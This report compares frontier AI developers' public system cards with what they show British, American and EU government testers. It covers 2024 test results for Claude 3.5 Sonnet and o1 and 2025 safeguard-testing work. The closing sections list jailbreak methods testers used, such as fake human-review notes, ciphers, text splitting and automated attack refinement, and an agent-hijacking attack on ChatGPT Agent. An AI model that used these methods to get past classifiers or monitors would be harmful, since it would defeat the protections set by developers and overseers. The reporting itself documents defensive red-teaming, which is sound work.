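# What AI developers publish about frontier models and what they show governments in confidence

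## The two channels: public reports and confidential disclosure

Companies that build the most capable AI models report on the models' safety through two channels, one public and one confidential. A company that releases a new model usually publishes a safety report, most often called a "system card". Several companies also give government bodies early access to models, along with documents and test results, in confidence. The leading developers include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). The government bodies are two testing institutes, one British and one American, and a supervisory office in the European Commission. There is disagreement over whether these bodies know much more than a careful reader of the public reports, and it is hard to settle because the confidential disclosures are secret.

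### System cards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, defines system cards as descriptions of the properties and risk profile of AI systems. Some developers use the older term "model card". Strictly, a model card describes only the model, while a system card also covers the parts of the product around it, such as filters and monitoring. In practice, documents with either name cover some of both.

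The developer writes the card about its own product, mostly from its own tests. A typical card describes what the model can do, how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities (such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks) and how well its safeguards worked. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

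Beyond that core, the cards differ a good deal, according to a comparison in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety sections, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 has the most detail on the system as a whole, including assessments of the model's welfare. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, and Google's card for Gemini 3 covers training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety. In a larger sample of 100 model cards, the technical categories appeared in more than 90% of cards, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

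A long card may still contain very little from outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 card ran to 122 pages, with 36 on severe risks, 29 on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intended) and two on external evaluations.

Developers also keep much information from both the public and governments. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they often do not disclose what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development or how their models did in internal tests, and policymakers are among those who lack this information.

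### The government bodies

The present arrangements date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with the main AI companies, backed testing new models both before and after release. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, as far as they could do so safely. Testing a model before its public release, called pre-deployment testing, requires access that the public does not have.

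The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the summit, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024, and that April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes its work as a secondary check and the institute as "not a regulator". The institute does not designate any system as safe, and it has no power over a company's decision to release one. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work would not change, although the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom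 of speech.

The American institute, US AISI, began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce, after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Its access to models dates from 29 August 2024, when NIST announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. US AISI also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

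In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements and focused the tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also made the center responsible for assessing foreign AI systems. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026.

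CAISI now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears on NIST's page. The change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. The center's agreements and results from June 2025 until then carry the name CAISI, which remains more familiar. The center is small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

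The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, whereas UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements with companies. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the office a safety and security report, called the Model Report, on each model.

### What developers publish, what they hand over and what governments find

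Discussions of government access tend to conflate three kinds of information. The first is what a developer publishes, chiefly in the system card. The second is what it gives a government but does not publish, which is confidential disclosure in the strict sense. The third is what the government finds in its own tests, which it may publish, share only with the developer, or keep to itself.

Government testers' findings can include things the developer did not know. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding paper for its institute, says that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because testers with security clearance can draw on knowledge that no company has. The company also receives incomplete information about the tests and their results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, staff at the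 UK AI Security Institute asked for guarantees that developers would not log their tests, and wanted companies to be able to trust the results without seeing the full method. They were still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might touch national security. So when a system card mentions that a government institute tested the model, readers cannot tell from that statement alone what the institute received, what it found, or how much of that the developer has seen.

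### Six kinds of information

The two channels are easier to compare piece by piece than as wholes. Six kinds of information matter.

The most obvious material shared in confidence is test results, including scores, success rates and the judgments of experts who probed a model. When the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, UK AISI kept its biology findings out of the public report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Readers can tell from the report that these findings exist, but not what they are.

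A test's methods and items are its procedures, scoring rules and questions. A developer or government can publish a score but withhold the questions, because a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the ability being tested. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale reported that the best models answered about 67% correctly, and its head of policy stressed that the data is "held out", so models cannot have seen it.

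Access to the model covers which version testers get, how long they have it and how deeply they can work with it. The public gets the finished product with its safeguards on. Testers often want a reduced-safeguard version, with some or all of the safeguards removed, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around it. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute asked for a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones, alongside the version meant for release. It also wanted to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off and train the model further.

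Such access is less useful when testers have little time. The institute estimates that light automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, that a standard round with some manual work takes about as long, and that a deep assessment with full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. A tester who receives a model a few days before release can do little beyond the light tests.

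Companies write internal safety documents for their own staff, including policies, risk assessments and descriptions of how their filters work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI publishes its rules for users but not the guidance its staff use to apply them.

A developer's reasons for releasing a model are separate from the test results. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help a novice with a dangerous procedure, but releases it anyway because it trusts its filters. A government could have the test result without ever seeing the argument that the filters are good enough. UK AISI's feedback can inform such a judgment, but the institute takes no responsibility for it.

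On 16 October 2026 CAISSI and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, meaning cases in which something went wrong in training, in testing or after release. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. The agencies ask organisations to tell the government whenever an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operator set, and to report near-misses as well. Their request for public disclosure is softer, asking organisations to share details where appropriate and as early as feasible. If an agent nearly escaped its test environment, a company could follow the guidance by reporting this to CAISSI and the National Security Agency, the two recipients the practices name for such reports, and deciding that publication was not appropriate.

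### What "substantially more" could mean

A government might simply receive more material than the public, such as more pages, more scores, and transcripts where the public gets a summary. This difference is the easiest to establish and the least informative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers can publish general details about risks without harming security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks. If they do, much of what they tell governments in confidence will be supporting detail for conclusions that are already public.

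Governments might also see things earlier than the public. Pre-deployment testing guarantees them some lead, and the lead can be long. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Early access is most useful when someone can use the time to fix a fault or warn the operators of a power grid. After release, the gap between what governments and the public know narrows. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that user reports, independent research and competitors' scrutiny then reach regulators whatever the company chooses to disclose. Most of that information is also available to the public. Regulators cannot establish for themselves that a model exists if a company uses it only internally.

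The most demanding sense is information that would change a judgment of risk. A developer might conclude in a card that its model gives novices little help with a dangerous pathogen. Four hundred unpublished transcripts that support this conclusion would not change a reader's judgment. A single unpublished session in which the model talked a beginner through the step that the card treats as the main obstacle would matter far more, despite being far less data. Evidence that governments receive a great deal of information does not show that they receive any that would change a judgment of risk.

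### Why outsiders see the confidential channel only indirectly

Governments keep parts of their testing secret. UK AISI keeps its methodology confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and in 2024 it planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results. Its staff use code names for each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise, and only people on a named list have access. Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* that the institute declined to say whose models it had tested when it published its first results in May 2024. In the US, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The Associated Press reported that by November CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

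Outsiders have only indirect evidence of what developers show governments in confidence. Developers mention government testers in their cards and blog posts, the institutes publish selected results, and laws specify what a regulator must receive. Occasionally, dated records of an incident show who knew of it first, or a former official talks to a reporter. Nearly all of this evidence comes from parties who choose what to release and have a reason to present the arrangement well. An institute's silence about a model is especially hard to interpret, because the institute may have found nothing of note, run out of time, or found something it considers too dangerous to publish. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in November 2024 that it could not release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material", which confirms that the last case occurs but doesn't show how often the withheld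 material would change anyone's mind.

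## The joint US and UK test reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI published two joint reports in late 2024 on models they had tested before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both developers also published their own safety reports. Readers can therefore compare what each company published about its model with what the two governments learned by testing it at about the same time.

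Anthropic released the new Sonnet on 22 October 2024 with a safety report, the *Model Card Addendum*, which is a 14-page supplement to the card for the older Claude 3 models. US AISI and UK AISI published a 47-page technical report on the new Sonnet on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published the same day, mentions the government tests in one sentence and describes them as "not included in this report". US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on o1 on 18 December. The institutes gave each company their initial findings before it released its model, but the public waited four weeks after release for the government results on Sonnet and 13 days for those on o1.

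The Sonnet addendum mentions the joint tests twice but gives no results from them. It also mentions testing by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, without giving results. OpenAI's o1 card includes results from METR, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and from the security company Gray Swan, but none from the US and UK institutes. OpenAI gave no reason. The institutes may not have finished their report, or they may have wanted to publish it themselves.

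The table compares each card with the joint report on the same model.

| Model and domain | Developer's card | Joint report adds | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: cyber | Improvement described in words, no scores | Scores on 47 UK tasks and 40 public tasks; hands-on probing of three tasks | The UK's private tasks; tests of social engineering |
| Sonnet: biology | Improvement described in words, no scores | US scores on a public benchmark | UK findings; scores on weapons knowledge |
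| Sonnet: AI development | Coding scores | US and UK scores for the model working as an agent | Results of METR's assessment |
| Sonnet: safeguards | Refusal rates; red-teaming described in words | Results under deliberate attack | Identity of the attacks; the UK's private set of harmful requests |
| o1: cyber | Scores on more than 100 challenges; "Low" risk rating | Scores on 47 UK tasks and 40 public tasks | Opinions of US security agencies' experts; the UK's private tasks |
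| o1: biology | Ten kinds of test, several on weapons; "Medium" risk rating | US scores on a public benchmark | UK findings |
| o1: AI development | "Low" risk rating for autonomy; METR's results | US and UK scores for the model working as an agent | The private METR tasks that UK AISI used |
| o1: safeguards | Refusal and attack-resistance scores; results of a public contest | Nothing | Any government test of the safeguards |

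Nearly all the public numbers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dangerous abilities come from the US and UK governments. OpenAI's own system card for o1, however, has more on biological weapons than the joint report does.

### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. US AISI and UK AISI had Sonnet for "a limited period of access" before its release. Staff began with a small development set of tasks and read the output by hand, looking for faults in the tests that held the model back, such as an unclear prompt or a broken tool. They corrected these faults and then ran the full set of tasks. With o1, some faults remained in the full run, so staff returned to the development tasks and then ran the full set again. This preparation makes the results more realistic, because members of the public have months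 to learn how to use a model well.

Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, a program that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This continued until the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, the programming language Python and a file editor. For cyber tasks the agents also had Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency (NSA) for working out what compiled software does.

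The institutes gave the same tasks to models that were already public, including the June 2024 version of Sonnet, GPT-4o and, in many of the tests, o1-preview. These comparisons help judge risk, because a new model that performs no better than one already in wide use probably adds little danger. The comparisons in the Sonnet report are slightly uneven because the testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI defended this choice as conservative, since it makes them less likely to miss a real advance in the new model.

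### Cyber results

Every cyber task was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak computer system and find a hidden string of text, the flag. Software can mark such a task by checking whether the model submitted the right string.

UK AISI used 47 of these tasks, 15 from a public hacking competition and 32 written privately by experts inside and outside the institute. Reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions.

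Both institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. For example, the Cybench task "Delulu" requires an attack on a compiled program, and the first human team to solve it needed 75 minutes. Sonnet found the flag in two of its ten attempts, and Pass@10 counts the task as solved, just as it would if all ten had succeeded. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 tasks at least once, which gives a Pass@10 score of 32.5%. Its average over all attempts is lower, at 26.5%, because "Delulu" then counts as only 0.2 of a task and the whole set adds up to 10.6 tasks out of 40.

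Pass@10 suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if not. But it doesn't show how reliable a model is. When US AISI later gave "Delulu" to o1, the model solved it in all ten attempts and received the same credit as Sonnet.

US AISI and UK AISI report that the new Sonnet had a Pass@10 of 90% on the UK tasks at technical non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level. The June version of Sonnet, the best of the other models, scored 82% and 29%. All the models failed three tasks at practitioner level or above.

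US AISI and UK AISI report that o1 scored 79% on non-expert cyber tasks, below the new Sonnet's 90%. O1's score on apprentice tasks is uncertain because the report gives two figures. The summary gives 46%, the same as Sonnet's, while the chapter of detailed results gives 36% for o1 and 46% for Sonnet on 13 tasks. The summary is probably right, because six tasks out of 13 is 46% and no whole number of tasks out of 13 is 36%. The 36% may have come from o1's score on the apprentice tasks that involve finding weaknesses, which the same chapter also gives as 36%. Outsiders cannot check this because UK AISI did not publish its cyber results task by task.

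US AISI's results were more favourable to o1. The model scored 45% on Cybench, against 35% for the best of the others. It solved every task that any other model solved, as well as three cryptography tasks that none of them did. It solved one of those three, "Permuted", in all ten attempts. The first human team to solve that task had needed 42 minutes.

Anthropic's card gives no comparable figures. Anthropic wrote only that Sonnet had improved at certain types of capture-the-flag challenge and that the model did not need the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of protection in the company's policy. Readers of the card could not tell how large the improvement was or how close Sonnet had come to the ASL-3 threshold. The joint report shows the size of the improvement on its own tasks, but does not relate the scores to Anthropic's threshold.

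OpenAI did publish scores for o1 on more than a hundred challenges. Given 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 46% at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. This was slightly worse than o1-preview, which scored 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following and rated o1's cyber risk as Low. US AISI, by contrast, found o1 ten percentage points ahead of o1-preview on Cybench.

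The government test gave the public a less reassuring comparison than the card did. But it is not strong evidence that OpenAI's rating was wrong, because the two sets of tasks differed, OpenAI allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use while US AISI allowed 100 messages, and the institutes tested a different version of the model. In the UK tests for finding and exploiting weaknesses, o1 was within the margin of error of the best existing models. In the US AISI tests, no model solved any of the 16 Cybench tasks that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

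UK AISI also probed Sonnet by hand on three tasks it had failed, giving hints or correcting its steps to find out how much help it needed. On the hardest task, Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the remaining one even with extra hints. On another, it could not write a working attack even after the testers supplied the right strategy and part of the code. On the last, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. These results bear more directly on risk than a percentage does, because they show how much work a skilled attacker would still have to do. The o1 report has no equivalent results. US AISI and UK AISI explain that UK AISI did not have time to assess the ceiling of o1's abilities and that more probing would have been more informative.

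### AI development results

The institutes also tested how well the models could do AI engineering. A model that is good at this could speed up AI research, or help someone build a specialised system for harmful tasks that the model could not do itself.

US AISI used MLAgentBench, a public set of challenges in which the agent receives a machine-learning model and tries to make it more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. It adapted just over half of them from METR's tasks. The tasks take human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. The UK figures in the table are average success rates, without credit for repeated attempts.

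| Test | Sonnet | Best other model tested with Sonnet | o1 | Best other model tested with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Sonnet's lead on MLAgentBench is smaller than it looks. US AISI and UK AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June version of Sonnet, which scored 46% in the detailed results but 48% in the summary. When US AISI retested the new Sonnet for the o1 report, with different limits on steps and running time, its score fell from 57% to 49%. For that second round, the text mentions nine challenges, but the results table has eight, and the averages match the eight. Differences of a few points in these tests are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

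The UK results for o1 are also hard to interpret. In one family of tasks, the agent has to notice whether the tools it is using contain bugs. o1 succeeded on 24% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 73% for o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI do not explain the gap, but they describe faults in how this early version of o1 used tools. If o1 had matched o1-preview on these tasks, its software-engineering average would have risen from 50% to about 57%, still below Sonnet's 67%.

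METR had similar trouble testing an earlier version of o1. OpenAI reports in the card that METR estimated about 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, many of them caused by incorrect use of tools. After METR adapted its software to o1, the model performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR did not consider this an upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI rated the risk from o1's autonomy, meaning its ability to act without human direction, as Low.

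Anthropic published more numbers on coding than on any other ability relevant to risk. Sonnet solved 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and 78% of those in an internal coding test, up from 64% for the June version. The joint report provides an outside check on these abilities and shows that they did not extend to longer machine-learning work. One task required an efficient way to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. UK AISI noticed that Sonnet tried many solutions but never tested its programs on a small part of the data first.

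### Biology results

The joint reports are least informative about biology, the domain where a secret government finding would matter most. All the published government results in biology come from US AISI's tests using LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. US AISI used five of the benchmark's eight question sets, which cover DNA and protein sequences, the design of cloning experiments, faults in laboratory procedures, and the reading of figures and tables. US AISI could compare the models with people because the benchmark's makers had recorded how experts with doctorates performed.

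Sonnet did worse than the experts on questions about cloning, laboratory procedures and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it could run biology software. US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 did worse than the experts in every category except tables, where it did about as well. o1 matched the experts on cloning when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

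For the o1 report, US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions as free-response questions. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some questions right by eliminating wrong options. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

None of these tests measured how much either model could help someone make a weapon. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI state that the US biology tests covered practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, US AISI remained uncertain how the scores would translate into real-world risk.

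OpenAI's card goes much further, and its biology tests included questions on every stage of creating a biological threat. In one test, 46 biologists compared answers from a version of o1 without safety training with those of human experts, and judged o1's answer more accurate 75% of the time. In another, six biologists worked with o1 for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Outside specialists tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological weapons, and rated 22 of them Medium risk and 12 Low. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but that it did not enable non-experts to create one, because this requires hands-on laboratory skill.

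US AISI used LAB-Bench's 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI used a harder version, turning what appear to be the same questions into open-ended ones, and asked 19 scientists with doctorates to answer them for comparison. Its models did worse than the typical scientist, which agrees with US AISI's result. The published government findings on o1's biology capabilities therefore add an independent check but little that would change a reader's view of the risk.

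Anthropic published much less about Sonnet. It reported better performance in tests of knowledge and skills related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave no scores. The LAB-Bench results are a poor substitute because they do not cover the weapons-related abilities that Anthropic tested.

Neither joint report covers nuclear or radiological weapons, although governments have an advantage in testing for these risks. OpenAI acknowledged that it used no classified information in its own nuclear tests and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

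### Safeguard results

The safeguards section of the Sonnet report found overall that known attack methods could get the model to comply with most of the harmful requests tested. US AISI and UK AISI describe this finding as consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems.

Anthropic's figures cover the model's responses to toxic and harmless prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The new Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the June version, and wrongly refused 5.3% of the harmless ones, down from 11.0%. Anthropic also said, without giving figures, that harm rates in its own red-teaming were similar to or slightly better than before. A reader who had only the addendum would know how often Sonnet refused ordinary harmful requests, but would have no measure of how well it resisted someone determined to get round its refusals.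 The joint report would probably change the judgment of a reader who had taken the refusal rates as a sign of strong protection, though it would not surprise anyone who knew the earlier research.

The o1 report has no section on safeguards, and US AISI and UK AISI do not explain why. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the release, so testing its safeguards might have told them little about the released model. The public had to rely on OpenAI's figures, which include results from a contest that Gray Swan ran. OpenAI reports that about 5% to 6% of the contestants' attempts to get harmful output from o1 succeeded.

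### What the institutes withheld

UK AISI's biology findings are the clearest omission from both reports, which state that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The wording is identical for two models from different companies, so readers can't use it to compare the models.

UK AISI also did not release the 32 private cyber tasks. US AISI and UK AISI briefly describe a few examples and explain that private tasks can also represent particular kinds of misuse. UK AISI compared Sonnet's scores on the public and private tasks to see whether exposure to the public ones in training had distorted the results. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could mean that it had seen some of the public ones before. UK AISI considered the comparison highly uncertain because the samples were small and the two sets contained different kinds of tasks. It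 still took the result as some evidence that its main conclusions did not depend on the model having seen the answers.

In the section on safeguards, the institutes identify the attacks only by labels. UK AISI also kept private a set of 115 harmful requests about criminal activity, which it developed in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It published success rates for the part of the set it used.

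US AISI brought in experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the o1 tests. They read records of the models' attempts at Cybench and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how well the models might do in real operations of concern. US AISI and UK AISI describe this review in their account of the methods, but the results chapter includes none of the experts' opinions. The experts may have said nothing that the scores did not already show, but they were considering whether success in a competition would carry over to a real attack, which the scores do not measure.

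The o1 report also briefly mentions additional testing of o1-preview. It gives one finding, that the model could warn users when a technique might trigger security monitoring and advise them on avoiding it. The institutes do not describe the method or any other results, so they had evidently learned more about o1-preview than the two reports contain.

Some of these omissions could matter more than others. Readers can do without the private cyber tasks and the identities of the attacks because the institutes published the resulting scores. The institutes published no equivalent for the biology findings or the security experts' opinions. Any withheld evidence that would change a judgment of risk is most likely in those findings or opinions, but the published reports do not show whether there is any.

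### The testers' own limits

In both reports, the institutes state that their findings are preliminary and partial, and do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The results are therefore not evidence that a government approved a release, and even a high score does not prove that the release was a mistake. The institutes measured what the models could do in a few domains. Estimating a risk would also require knowing who might misuse the model, what other help they had and how well the rest of the developer's protections worked.

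Short access also limited the tests. Neither report gives start or end dates for the testing. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find ways to improve Sonnet's performance and get round its safeguards that the institutes had not found, and they planned longer tests after the release. OpenAI's card for o1 states that its private red-teamers had access to successive versions from October to early December 2024, but it gives no such dates for the governments.

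The version tested mattered most for o1. US AISI and UK AISI tested one without the full set of mitigations, which could have made it more willing to attempt harmful tasks than the public product. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The scores from this early version may therefore understate what o1 could do.

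The tests were also narrow. Most of the UK cyber tasks required only non-expert or apprentice skills, and none required skills close to those of a state's hackers. There were also few tasks. On Cybench, the standard error of o1's 45% is eight percentage points. At apprentice level in the UK tests, one task moves the score by seven or eight points, so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% is a difference of one task. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and a determined attacker could afford more attempts.

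In late 2024 the governments had earlier access than the public and some unpublished findings, but because of these limits they did not have a complete picture of either model. They may have learned less about o1 and biology from their own tests than readers could learn from OpenAI's system card, unless the unpublished British work went much further than the American work.

### What the reports reveal about confidential disclosure

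The joint reports show what governments found but reveal almost nothing about what the developers told them. The institutes describe their tasks, tools and scores at length. They mention no internal risk assessment, safety policy or description of filters from Anthropic or OpenAI, and they don't give either company's reasons for releasing its model.

The most concrete evidence of special access is in an appendix to the Sonnet report. To grade how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were, US AISI used a "helpful-only" version of Sonnet, which US AISI and UK AISI describe as a reduced-safeguard version that is not publicly available. An ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst answers. The institutes do not mention using the helpful-only version to measure Sonnet's abilities in biology or hacking, where it would have been most informative. For o1, the institutes state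 that some mitigations were absent but not which ones, and they do not say that their version was the "pre-mitigation" model OpenAI used for its own worst-case tests.

According to OpenAI, METR did not know the formats in which o1 had learned to use tools, or other details of its training that would have helped METR judge its abilities. US AISI and UK AISI met the same kind of problem with tools and worked around it by adjusting their own software. They do not mention any help from OpenAI. The company may have given them the formats without either side recording it, or it may have given them no more than it gave METR.

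## What developers say they give government testers

The joint reports of 2024 did not specify what the developers had told the institutes. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of it in a short account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both companies presented the work as a success. UK AISI welcomed the two accounts the same day and directed readers to them. It is unlikely to have done so if the main claims were false, but the companies chose what to include.

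### Access that the public never had

Most of the access the companies describe was for testing safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), in May 2025 UK AISI began looking for ways round the company's protections against biological misuse. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes' tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse).

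| Kind of material | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Helpful-only versions with some safeguards removed | Versions from completely unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguard designs | Unreleased prototypes; details of the design | Unreleased prototypes; details of the design; known weaknesses; "safeguards reports" |
| Internal policies | Guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content rules, with specific prohibited requests and grading criteria |
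| Monitor outputs | Written reasoning of the models that check for misuse | Scores from the classifiers |
| Account bans | Switched off for the testers | Not mentioned |

Seeing the monitor outputs helps a tester a great deal. An ordinary attacker learns only that a request failed, but a tester who can see the classifier's score can tell whether a change of wording brought the request closer to getting through, and can build on the changes that helped. The written reasoning of OpenAI's monitor can also show why the monitor flagged a request. OpenAI switched off account bans, which let UK AISI keep trying after a member of the public would have been banned. It also disabled individual safeguards so that the testers could examine the others separately, and built special test setups in response to their results.

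Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version of Anthropic's model first and then adapt it to increasingly strong protections. Anthropic adds that helpful-only versions allowed the institutes to grade harmful answers precisely and measure what the models could do. In the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI mentioned a helpful-only version only as a grader, so testers may have gained deeper access over the following year.

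The two accounts contain less detail about the American government than about the British one. OpenAI's long list applies only to UK AISI. The company says it gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the center's staff understand how the system worked, but it doesn't mention giving CAISI internal policies or helpful-only versions. Anthropic does not separate what it gave CAISI from what it gave UK AISI.

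### Faults that the testers found

CAISI's best-documented finding is an attack on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI staff found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

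OpenAI says CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it ran these tests on the released system. So for a short time, the government and the company knew of a serious weakness in a product that people were already using. Publishing it then would have helped attackers. The public learned of it in September, when the information no longer affected anyone's safety.

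UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened after each round. The two met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests with little adaptation. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led the company to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. One group of configuration faults had let harmful material pass in or out of the product unchecked.

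OpenAI says UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. OpenAI also says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the institute's special access. Weaknesses found with that access can therefore make a product look more vulnerable to ordinary attackers than it is.

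Anthropic describes five kinds of weakness:

- Government testers got past early classifiers by adding false notes, for example that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched this fault.
- They developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for the single attack would have left similar ones open.
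- They disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters, and Anthropic improved its detection.
- They broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic adjusted its filters.
- They built software that improves attacks automatically. It had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

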